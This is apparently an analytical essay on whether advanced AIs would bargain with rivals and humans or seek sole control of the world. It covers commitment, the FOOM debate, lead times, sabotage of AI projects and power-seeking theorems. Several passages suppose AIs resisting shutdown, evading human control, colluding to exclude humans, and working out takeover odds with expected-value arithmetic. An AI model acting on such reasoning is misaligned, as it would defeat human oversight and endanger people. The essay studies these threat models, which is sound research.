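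An AI may learn little about a rival even from reading the right code. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Most of what a modern AI does comes from numbers that it learned in training, and its intentions aren't written out in them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the problem to studying a tiny worm. Researchers had a map of its 302 neurons but still understood little of how they worked together.

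More capable AIs might redesign themselves so that others could understand them more easily. They might also jointly build an arbitrator, a much more powerful system whose only job would be to judge whether each of them meant to keep its commitments. If they all watched its construction, no single AI could easily bias it. However, the arbitrator would take a lot of resources to build, and it would have to remain much more capable than the AIs it judged. Simple automatic devices could help with some promises, because a device that responds to a sensor is easier to inspect than a mind.

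Dai's merger does not require reading an existing mind, but each parent still has to be sure that the other has handed over everything, including any dormant copies. Dai also considers minds that cannot merge and would have to rewrite their own goals, perhaps with a trusted third party checking the result. He asks who the third party would be when only two such minds remain.

### Who signs for an unfinished project?

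An unfinished AI cannot make commitments, so its developers would have to make them on its behalf. They could agree to stop development, or to build an AI that would honor the agreement. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives an example of the second approach, in which developers write impartial bargaining norms into a document that describes how their AI should behave and that outsiders can audit. The paper's model does not include human developers' strategic choices.

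Somebody would have to inspect laboratories and computer chips to check whether people had kept a promise to stop, because reading code would not show it. The agreement would also have to bind anyone who later became able to build an AI, including people who had never signed it. Its enforcers would need authority over every country, like the agency in the Baruch Plan, and they might amount to a singleton.

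Human control can also weaken a finished AI's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only if people cannot intervene. If an AI's owners can retrain it or switch it off, its promise is little more credible than theirs. This gives people who want to make firm commitments a reason to hand control to an AI.

In Saklakov's game between an AI and the people who can shut it down, a binding promise could bring peace if taking over would make the AI lose more than the critical cost. But it is hard to find a penalty that an AI could not cancel once it was in charge.

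### More than a token share

Both sides prefer any settlement within the bargaining range to war, but some of these settlements may be very unequal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* says that compromises necessarily give more weight to the powerful. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.999, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.0005. A would accept nothing below 0.9985, so B could get at most 0.0015. If fighting would reduce B's payoff by more than 0.001, B would do better to surrender for nothing than to fight.

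A thousandth of the accessible universe would be far more than humanity has ever used. But the range does not guarantee B even that much, and the most B could get shrinks toward zero as A becomes more certain to win and would lose less by fighting.

Glass's experiments offer some hope for the weaker side. In his game, one player reads a description of the other's strategy and then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Every strategy plays both roles against every other, and a language model determines what each would do. Of nine strategies, the one that always kept everything came last. The winner shared with every strategy that would share with it, and with no others.

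The game favors sharing for two reasons that may not apply to a dominant AI. Every strategy sometimes plays the weaker side, so it benefits from being known to share. Glass also assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so with 60 units at stake, receiving one equal split makes up for giving about five. For a maximizer that values every unit equally, receiving one split makes up for giving only one, so exchanging splits brings no gain. A dominant AI might still share if it expected to meet something stronger that would judge it by its strategy. Glass has a similar case in mind, a first meeting between civilizations in space.

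The weaker side could get better terms if it were able to damage what the stronger side stood to win. If B could destroy a fifth of the prize while losing, A would be willing to give up about a fifth to avoid the war. B would then have good reason to build the most destructive weapon it could. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that agents that can make binding commitments may also be able to make credible threats, which would encourage extortion. Forethought fears that if some agents carried out their threats, the future could end up worse than nothing.

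### When capable AIs would still fight

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives three reasons why AGIs (AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) might fight even if they can inspect copies of each other and build a joint successor. Making themselves transparent might take so long that they fall behind in a race. They might also learn to fight destructive wars before they learn to inspect one another. Some minds may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them.

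The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI, when AIs would first decide whether to remove rivals. Later AIs might solve these problems, but only if the early ones had not already fought.

Honesty and binding promises also don't prevent incompatible commitments. In the original example, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.75, while B, not knowing this, binds itself to accept no less than 0.35. Either demand could be met on its own, but together they add up to 1.1, so the two sides fight.

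Clifton suggests, as one remedy, a commitment with a second stage, so that if their first demands clash, the AIs bargain again instead of going to war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for conditional commitments of this kind, and for agents that commit gradually as they learn about each other. It does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own strategy. A reader of the post proposed making a clash harmful but not fatal. If two AIs each demanded 51% and punished each other in proportion to the shortfall, each would end up with 47%.

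Some agents might mind the losses of war less. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to want only to harm its rival, but milder spite would also narrow the bargaining range, because the rival's losses would partly make up for the AI's own. Training could produce such spite if developers selected AIs for beating their opponents, since an AI can improve its relative score by giving up some points to make others lose more. A paperclip maximizer has no spite, so it would lack this reason to fight.

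Clifton also warns that making AIs somewhat better at commitment could do more harm than good. Perfect credibility might prevent many wars, but a partial improvement might lead agents to make more threats that they then have to carry out.

### Bargains between AIs and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He sees a significant chance that bargaining would fail, because nobody has fought such a war before and an AI's test scores are a poor guide to its odds of victory. The AI's power might also be growing too fast for people to trust any deal with it.

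An optimist could reply that both sides would find the odds of winning equally hard to judge, so they might still agree on them. Fearon's theory supports this, because rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Goldstein answers that AIs and people may interpret evidence very differently, and that people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as obedient tools. If each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning a war, and expected its losses from fighting to equal 10% of the prize's value, each would demand at least 60% of the prize, and no division could satisfy both.

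Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on focal points, which are solutions obvious enough that each side expects the other to choose them. A river can serve as a border, and armies can spare each other's civilians. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or territory to spare in return, and their data centers may be inside human cities.

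Another objection is that neither AIs nor people would act as a single party. Goldstein replies that they would not need to, since AIs without a government could still fight a civil war. Peace might then be harder to arrange, because whoever signed an agreement for a loose group of AIs would have to make the rest comply.

He proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. People could also give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or property rights, so that both sides would lose valuable trade by fighting. He suggests creating focal points with an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, a published "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

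These proposals are for AIs that people could plausibly fight. Goldstein says his model would not apply to a dramatically stronger AI, just as it does not apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens.

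## The case that sole control is out of reach or would not last

An AI that was far stronger than everyone else would have little reason to make a deal with anyone. Some critics doubt that any single AI could get that far ahead. Others argue that an AI would gain less from even a successful takeover than it seems, because it would still face every danger unrelated to its rivals.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

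In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. They later published the exchange as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he said that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

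His reason was that an AI could work on its own design. Natural selection made brains, and brains made science and machines, but neither has done much to redesign itself. An AI that rewrote its own code would be a better designer after each round, so it might find the next improvement sooner.

Hanson replied that people have long used tools to improve other tools without taking over the world. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers were especially suited to improving other tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and it used its own tools to develop new ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

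He also listed conditions that affect how far a leader pulls ahead. The gap grows when early wins bring more resources, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when firms need each other's products, when information leaks, and when common standards make leaked information easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

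Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed sharply about how easily AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that different AI systems stored knowledge in incompatible ways, so a new system usually did better to learn from scratch. Hanson expected commercial developers to adopt common standards, and thought AIs would improve mainly by accumulating knowledge. To get far ahead through better design alone, a project would need a long series of powerful insights. Hanson thought that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, multiplying it about a million times in total, would be nowhere near enough.

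Yudkowsky doubted that sharing discoveries would keep AI projects level. He thought it might work in nanotechnology, where a project would dominate only if the others failed to trade discoveries. But he expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, so even after years of honest sharing, one project's next discovery could enable it to take over the world.

Events since then have partly supported each of them. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, yet developers built today's language models in much that way. But several companies now train similar models by similar methods, which is closer to the world Hanson described. Neither development shows what will happen once AIs do most of the work of improving AI.

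Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI development to be spread across many systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of AI services that each perform certain tasks. Some services develop new ones, so AI research speeds up without any single agent rewriting itself. People could still build self-modifying agents, but probably in a world that already had superintelligent abilities of every kind. An agent that tried to take over might then face defenders with tools as good as its own. This would protect the defenders only if they were already using those tools and no developer was keeping much better ones to itself.

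A world of many competing AIs might not be safe for people either. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with each other than that humans would keep up with AIs. He thought the AIs could easily agree to cut humans out. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could hardly exterminate humans without endangering those institutions.

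### How long a lead would be enough?

One AI project might be able to take over the world even if progress were gradual and widely shared. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but gives at least a 30% chance that one project will gain that ability.

Kokotajlo argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

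The leader could pull ahead even if its rivals together made more discoveries. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use every published discovery plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish half. After a year the leader has 57 discoveries to work with and each rival has 50, although the rivals made 90 between them. The gap would grow faster if each discovery also sped up research.

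Rivals can catch up through leaks and spying, but Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on humans. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project.

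The need for money could also help rivals catch up. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AIs might gain and keep power, considers a leader that earns the most by selling its discoveries or renting out its AI. Rivals could then buy much of what made the leader strong. To break away, the leader might have to stop selling and set its AI to improving itself. But Kokotajlo thinks investors or governments could support a project through several years without those sales.

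Some of his figures are questionable. In his scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he says would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range falls short of the 30 years he needs. He describes the whole case as an argument by analogy and says he is not very confident in it.

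Kokotajlo also considers whether the other projects could pool their research against the leader. He thinks this would be hard because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as one project with a decisive advantage. Even if that is true, the coalition would still have stopped the leading AI from gaining sole control.

### Leads in late 2026

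Current leads are near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best publicly available closed models. By this measure, on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

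| Lead | Equivalent at 10 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution | Equivalent at 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 7 months | about 6 years | about 58 years |

By Kokotajlo's standard, a lead of six or seven months could be decisive if progress were close to 100 times as fast, but not if it were only 10 times as fast. The estimates of that lead compare downloadable models with closed ones, so they do not measure the leading company's lead over its closest competitor. They also leave out unreleased models, and Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to hide their best work.

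Test scores measure how well a model performs certain tasks, but its power over rivals also depends on how many copies it can run, what equipment they control and how well the rivals have prepared. A seven-month lead in hacking might be decisive if everyone's computers shared a weakness that only the leader could find, but it might help very little against rivals that kept their most important systems offline.

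In Katja Grace's 2014 discussion, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs. Another reader objected that a project would not need most of the world's economy if it could capture a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano also thought that if AI research abruptly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90%.

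Nuclear weapons make the required lead even larger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if the state's military power grew so quickly that other states could neither keep up nor intervene. The state would also have to prevent a nuclear-armed enemy from credibly threatening to retaliate.

Defenders may need less strength than the attacker. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that rivals only have to become strong enough to resist. They may also have time to do so, because a discovery takes a while to become a weapon. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. AI could greatly shorten that delay, but it might also help defenders respond faster.

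### Sabotaging the leader

Trying to take over the world gives others a reason to join forces against the attempt. Hanson warned in 2008 that if someone announced a plan to build an AI for this purpose, most people who thought it could work would see the plan as an act of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments already have both the motive and the means to stop such a project. A country that builds a superintelligence has its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control, and endangers everyone if it doesn't, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way. A government that expects this has less reason to start.

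Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could begin by spying on a project, then have a well-placed or blackmailed insider tamper with its training data or the model. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles. Building the datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

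Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about a race between the United States and China. They argue that if superintelligence is valuable enough to race for, it is also dangerous enough to justify attacking whoever is about to get it. They see three exceptions: the rival might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rival might hold back because it expects to win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required.

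A critic objects in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that this deterrence works only if everyone knows it exists. Each government would have to take superintelligence seriously, believe its rivals do too, and expect them to act in time. Countries have rarely launched preventive attacks, even when they had good strategic reasons to. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The critic also doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, since developers keep backups and AIs will take over more of the work that human saboteurs could spoil.

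Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and a clear ladder of responses, so that governments don't mistake ordinary AI services for a bid to dominate the world. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. An AI that plans centuries ahead could hide its intentions or wait for the standoff to end. In Hanson's description of the kind of takeover Yudkowsky feared, the AI is never both weak and visible, so nobody can destroy it in time.

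Other AIs might also act together against an aggressor. *Paths to singleton* considers agents that jointly punish anyone who takes resources by force. But if they responded slowly, a strong enough aggressor might take enough resources at the start to hold them off.

The threat of sabotage can deter governments because they care a great deal about survival. An agent that does not discount the future may be much harder to deter. In an earlier example, such an agent had about a 45% chance of winning sole control if it waited ten years for a better opportunity. Suppose its preparations alarmed others, raising the chance that they would destroy it from 1% to about 20% a year. It would then have only a 14% chance of surviving the ten years, and a 7% chance of both surviving and winning. It should still go ahead, because the background hazard in that example was so low that a 0.1% chance of winning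 was enough. Poor odds would deter this agent only if sole control were worth much less to it.

### The dangers that remain

Sole control is worth less if the agent remains in danger after its rivals are gone. Suppose rivals and all other dangers each pose a 1% risk of ruin per year. Under the earlier hazard-rate formula, an agent that does not discount expects 50 units of value from coexistence and 100 from sole control. If a failed attack means total loss, the agent needs a 50% chance of success to justify attacking, so a 7% chance is far too low.

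The agent may care about the year 10,000 as much as about next year, but it has almost no chance of surviving that long. A fight could also do lasting damage. If that damage raised the background hazard from 1% to 2%, the winner would be no better off than it had been alongside its rival.

Natural disasters are probably a small part of this hazard. People have survived for well over 100,000 years, so disasters that could wipe them out must be rare. An AI might be more fragile in some ways, because a solar storm that did people little direct harm could destroy its power grid. It might be hardier in other ways, since it could keep copies of itself underground or in space.

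The AI's own faults could be more dangerous. It might misunderstand some part of physics and run a disastrous experiment, or a software error might spread through every machine it controlled. Its goals could also drift if it often rewrote itself, because a small mistake in how it represented its goal might leave it working toward the wrong thing. For the original goal, this could be as bad as losing to a rival.

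The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes a parallel argument about humanity in *High Risk, Low Reward*. People who think the risk of human extinction is high often conclude that reducing it is enormously valuable. In Thorstad's simplest model, each century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each century carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century.

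Suppose people eliminated all of this century's risk, but later centuries stayed as dangerous as before. The expected value would rise from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of *v*, the value of one century. The gain is the same at any level of risk, because the survivors still face the next century's dangers. Thorstad concludes that when risk is high, reducing it is astronomically valuable only if the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The idea that risk will fall this way is known as the "time of perils".

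An AI that removed its rivals for good would gain more than this, because it would end one source of danger in every future century. But in both cases, how much the agent gains by escaping one danger depends on how long it would survive the others.

### Could a singleton make itself safer?

A singleton might be able to reduce the other dangers too. It would not have to prepare for war, so it could put more resources into backups and repairs. It could also test each change to itself for as long as it liked, whereas an AI in a race might have to adopt a risky upgrade to avoid being overtaken by a competitor.

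Suppose sole control let the AI cut its background hazard from 1% to 0.1%. Its future would then be worth 1,000 units instead of 100. Because it expects 50 units from coexistence, a 5% chance of success would justify an attack.

The agent might be able to make the same improvements without removing its rivals. They all have an interest in deflecting asteroids, and a treaty could slow a race to adopt risky upgrades. But if the agent could cut its background hazard to 0.1% with or without rivals, coexistence would be worth about 91 units and sole control 1,000, so a 9% chance of success would be enough to justify trying for sole control. Reducing other dangers gives the agent more reason to remove its rivals, because they become a larger share of the remaining danger.

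A high background hazard makes little difference if it is temporary. Suppose the background hazard is 1% a year for a century and then falls to 0.001%, while the rival hazard stays at 1% forever. Coexistence is worth about 57 units. Sole control is worth about 36,900, because the agent has a 37% chance of surviving the first century and can then expect to last another 100,000 years. The agent should therefore try for sole control even if its chance of success is slightly below 1 in 600.

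The agent might also be unsure how safe it could become. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the background hazard will always be 1% and a 10% chance that it is really 0.001%, it expects about 55 units from coexistence and 10,090 from sole control. A 0.6% chance of success would then be enough to justify an attempt. Nearly all of the value of sole control comes from the small chance of a very long future, so the objection from other dangers is strong only if the agent is almost certain that its background hazard will never become very low.

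### Copies and successors

The best reason to expect a lasting hazard may be that a singleton has to trust its own parts. Suppose an AI runs a million copies of itself, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of acquiring different goals and overthrowing the rest. The total risk is then about 0.1% a year, so even with no other dangers, the AI would last only about 1,000 years on average.

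Some arguments about singletons leave this problem out. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goal will coordinate well enough to count as one agent, and treats singletons as stable once they form. Wu contrasts AIs with companies, where employees may put their own interests first, and claims that the parts of an AI would never betray it because they share its goals. This may be true of copies whose goals stay the same, but it is no reason to expect their goals to stay the same. Yudkowsky's list of factors from the 2008 debate includes the possibility that a successful competitor will divide into many different descendants.

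An AI could protect its goal by storing it in several places and correcting any version that differed from the others. If three copies vote on every important decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, two or more will go wrong in the same year only about 0.03% of the time. Voting does not protect against a flaw that all three share, such as a mistake in the original design. The AI could make the copies less alike so that they shared fewer flaws, but it would then be harder to check that they still had the same goal.

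A more capable successor is harder to check, because the AI may not understand it well enough to predict what it will do. People have this problem with advanced AI, and the AI would have it with its own successor. A singleton could wait to build a successor until it had solved the problem, or never build one, but an AI with rivals might not be able to wait.

Distance would make copies harder to control. If a singleton sent a copy of itself to a star 1,000 light-years away, it could not learn of a change in the copy's goals for at least 1,000 years, and its response would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. By then the copy might have built an army, or many copies of its own.

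## The case that real AI systems would not reason this way

The hazard-rate arithmetic applies to an agent that picks whatever maximizes expected total value over all of time. Nobody has built such an agent, and perhaps nobody will. AI systems might instead have goals that are modest, expire, or compete with scruples about how to behave. Some researchers have tried to prove that agents with almost any goal would still want power. Critics think these proofs are a poor guide to real systems, and experiments on language models now offer some evidence of how today's systems behave.

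### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and his co-authors presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They concern an agent in a simple world with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. Turner and colleagues looked for things that optimal policies have in common across many different goals. They define the power of a state *s* as

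Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount factor, *V*(*s*) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer change. The average covers a range of possible goals. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent must either accept shutdown or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay forever in whichever room it picks. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent is stuck with that state's reward. The corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three random numbers.

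Most goals also make the corridor the better choice. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 among the shutdown state and the three rooms. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward accepts shutdown only if the shutdown state gets the 3, which happens in 6 of the 24. With a thousand rooms, it would accept shutdown in one case out of 1,001. The general theorem has the same logic. If one set of final situations contains a relabeled copy of another, then, under certain conditions, at least as many goals favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

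This theorem is about agents that do not discount future rewards. An agent that maximized only its next reward would compare the reward in the corridor with the reward for shutdown, and with random rewards it would be equally likely to choose either. Turner's team also proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor, but only in worlds with a kind of symmetry that is hard to find.

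The proofs cover the agent's own survival and freedom of choice. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". That conjecture, if true, would matter far more for rivals, but they have not proved it. Their model has only one decision-maker, so no rival can bargain, retaliate or make peace. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others.

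"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) cautions that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality by considering many kinds of decision-making, including random choice and choices based on learning. They found a similar tendency to keep options open in many procedures that can be directed at different goals. But this tendency is much weaker than a plan to remove every rival.

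### Useful goals and actual conduct

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often infer too much from the claim that power would help agents with many different goals. It doesn't follow that those agents will pursue power, let alone that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

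The example challenges the assumption that people will build something like a paperclip maximizer. It does not affect the arithmetic, because a paperclip maximizer has no such scruples. Developers might build one by accident, because training can reward the wrong thing or produce a goal that leads the system astray in new surroundings. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

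Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. I think this is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish. But it shows that a language model can recognize the limits people leave unstated when they give it a goal.

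Thorstad also denies that avoiding shutdown implies disempowering everyone. The theorems would support that conclusion only if an AI thought it had to disempower everyone to survive. An AI might instead keep backups, make itself useful or reach an agreement. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even close off options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. The case for removing every rival includes a premise meant to fill this gap, that any surviving rival poses a risk every year. If the AI could end that risk with less effort, its wish to survive would give it no reason to go further.

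His cleverest objection adds "Dreamland" to the agent's world. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most goals favor going there. People could then make AIs safe by giving them a big enough Dreamland.

A defender of the theorems could answer that a sophisticated agent would recognize Dreamland as shutdown with more states. A paperclip maximizer would, because Dreamland contains no paperclips. But in that case, the number of states an option leads to does not decide the agent's behavior, so the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

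The theorems also count goals as if an AI could easily have had any rearrangement of its values. Thorstad gives the example of a decent person who could help an old lady across the street but could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values would favor one of the crimes. That does not make the person lucky to be decent, because an upbringing is not a random draw. Neither is training, though it is too imprecise to guarantee the values developers want.

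### Tarsney on ranking power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents tend to want power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney tries to find what is true in it without assuming discounted rewards or any particular kind of environment.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about an AI's goals, he gives the agent a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1. No outcome is favored in advance, any pattern of values is possible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

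A goal is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose an option that serves it as one that doesn't. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the option that serves it, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Tarsney proves results for four definitions of power.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | Strongest form of convergence |
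| --- | --- |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and at least one more if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak |
| A would extend B's range of lotteries in every direction if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict |

These results support the idea that agents usually have reason to survive. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get roughly the same lottery over outcomes that its destruction would leave it with, and it has other choices as well.

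But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so perhaps none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. He proves this by comparing the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can eliminate one and leave the other three with a 1/3 chance each. An agent with a boost can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the veto, which is worth 1 to it, to the boost, which is worth 5/6. A hard-to-please agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 prefers the boost, which is worth 1/2, to the veto, which is worth 1/3. We can't tell which power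 a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about how it got its goals.

### Near-absolute power

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of getting absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximizer, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably impossible, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly as its options change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well without such power, or that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

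This case matters for a singleton because an AI that could prevent any threat to its supremacy would have no opponent able to block its plans, which is about as close to absolute power as any agent could get. It would have both a veto and a boost, so it would not need to know which is better. Tarsney thinks that in a world where many strong agents compete and none can hope for such control, the general tendency to seek power may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do. His argument therefore depends on whether one AI could get that far ahead, which is disputed.

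Most agents would like to have absolute power, but fewer would try to get it if failure meant losing everything. Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it might fail. For a rough estimate, suppose sole control is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the value of living with its rivals is equally likely to be anything in between. The agent should try for sole control if its chance of success is greater than the value of living with its rivals. If that chance is 10%, 10% of random agents will try, and if it is 90%, 90% will.

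The patient maximizer is at an extreme end of this scale. In the earlier figures, it expected 100 units of value from coexistence and 100,000 from sole control, so coexistence is worth only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost any chance of success would therefore make an attempt at sole control worthwhile. The argument from patience adds the kind of information about goals that Tarsney considers necessary for prediction, but that information is correct only if AIs have such goals.

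An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, since one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. He leaves the exact conditions for later work. Two AIs that had merged their goals would be a little like these friends, but a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that both wanted all the metal would be rivals.

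### Goals with limits

In an essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assesses when an AI would have reason to seize power by comparing its best plan for doing so with its best alternative. The choice depends on how much the AI wants the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much it objects to the necessary steps, and how satisfied it would be without the power.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her normal life and live under a false name. She may decide against the theft because she likes her job, fears prison or thinks stealing is wrong, even though the money would be useful to her.

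Satisfaction matters most when a goal is limited and easy to reach. Suppose an AI wants to make a million paperclips, can finish in a year, and has no interest in making more. If a rival has a 1% chance per year of stopping it, the AI has about a 99% chance of success if it leaves the rival alone. It should attack only if its chance of winning is even higher. If it were certain to win without losing anything, attacking would still raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so a limited goal rules out only risky attacks.

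A deadline can have a similar effect. Carlsmith mentions an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to acquire and use it. If a rival has a 1% chance per year of stopping the AI, its chance of doing so within those ten minutes is about one in five million. Taking over the world would almost certainly take longer than the task. An AI with five years to build up a company has more reason to care about the rival, which has about a 5% chance of stopping it over that period. But the AI should still refuse any attack with less than a 95% chance of success if failure would mean losing everything.

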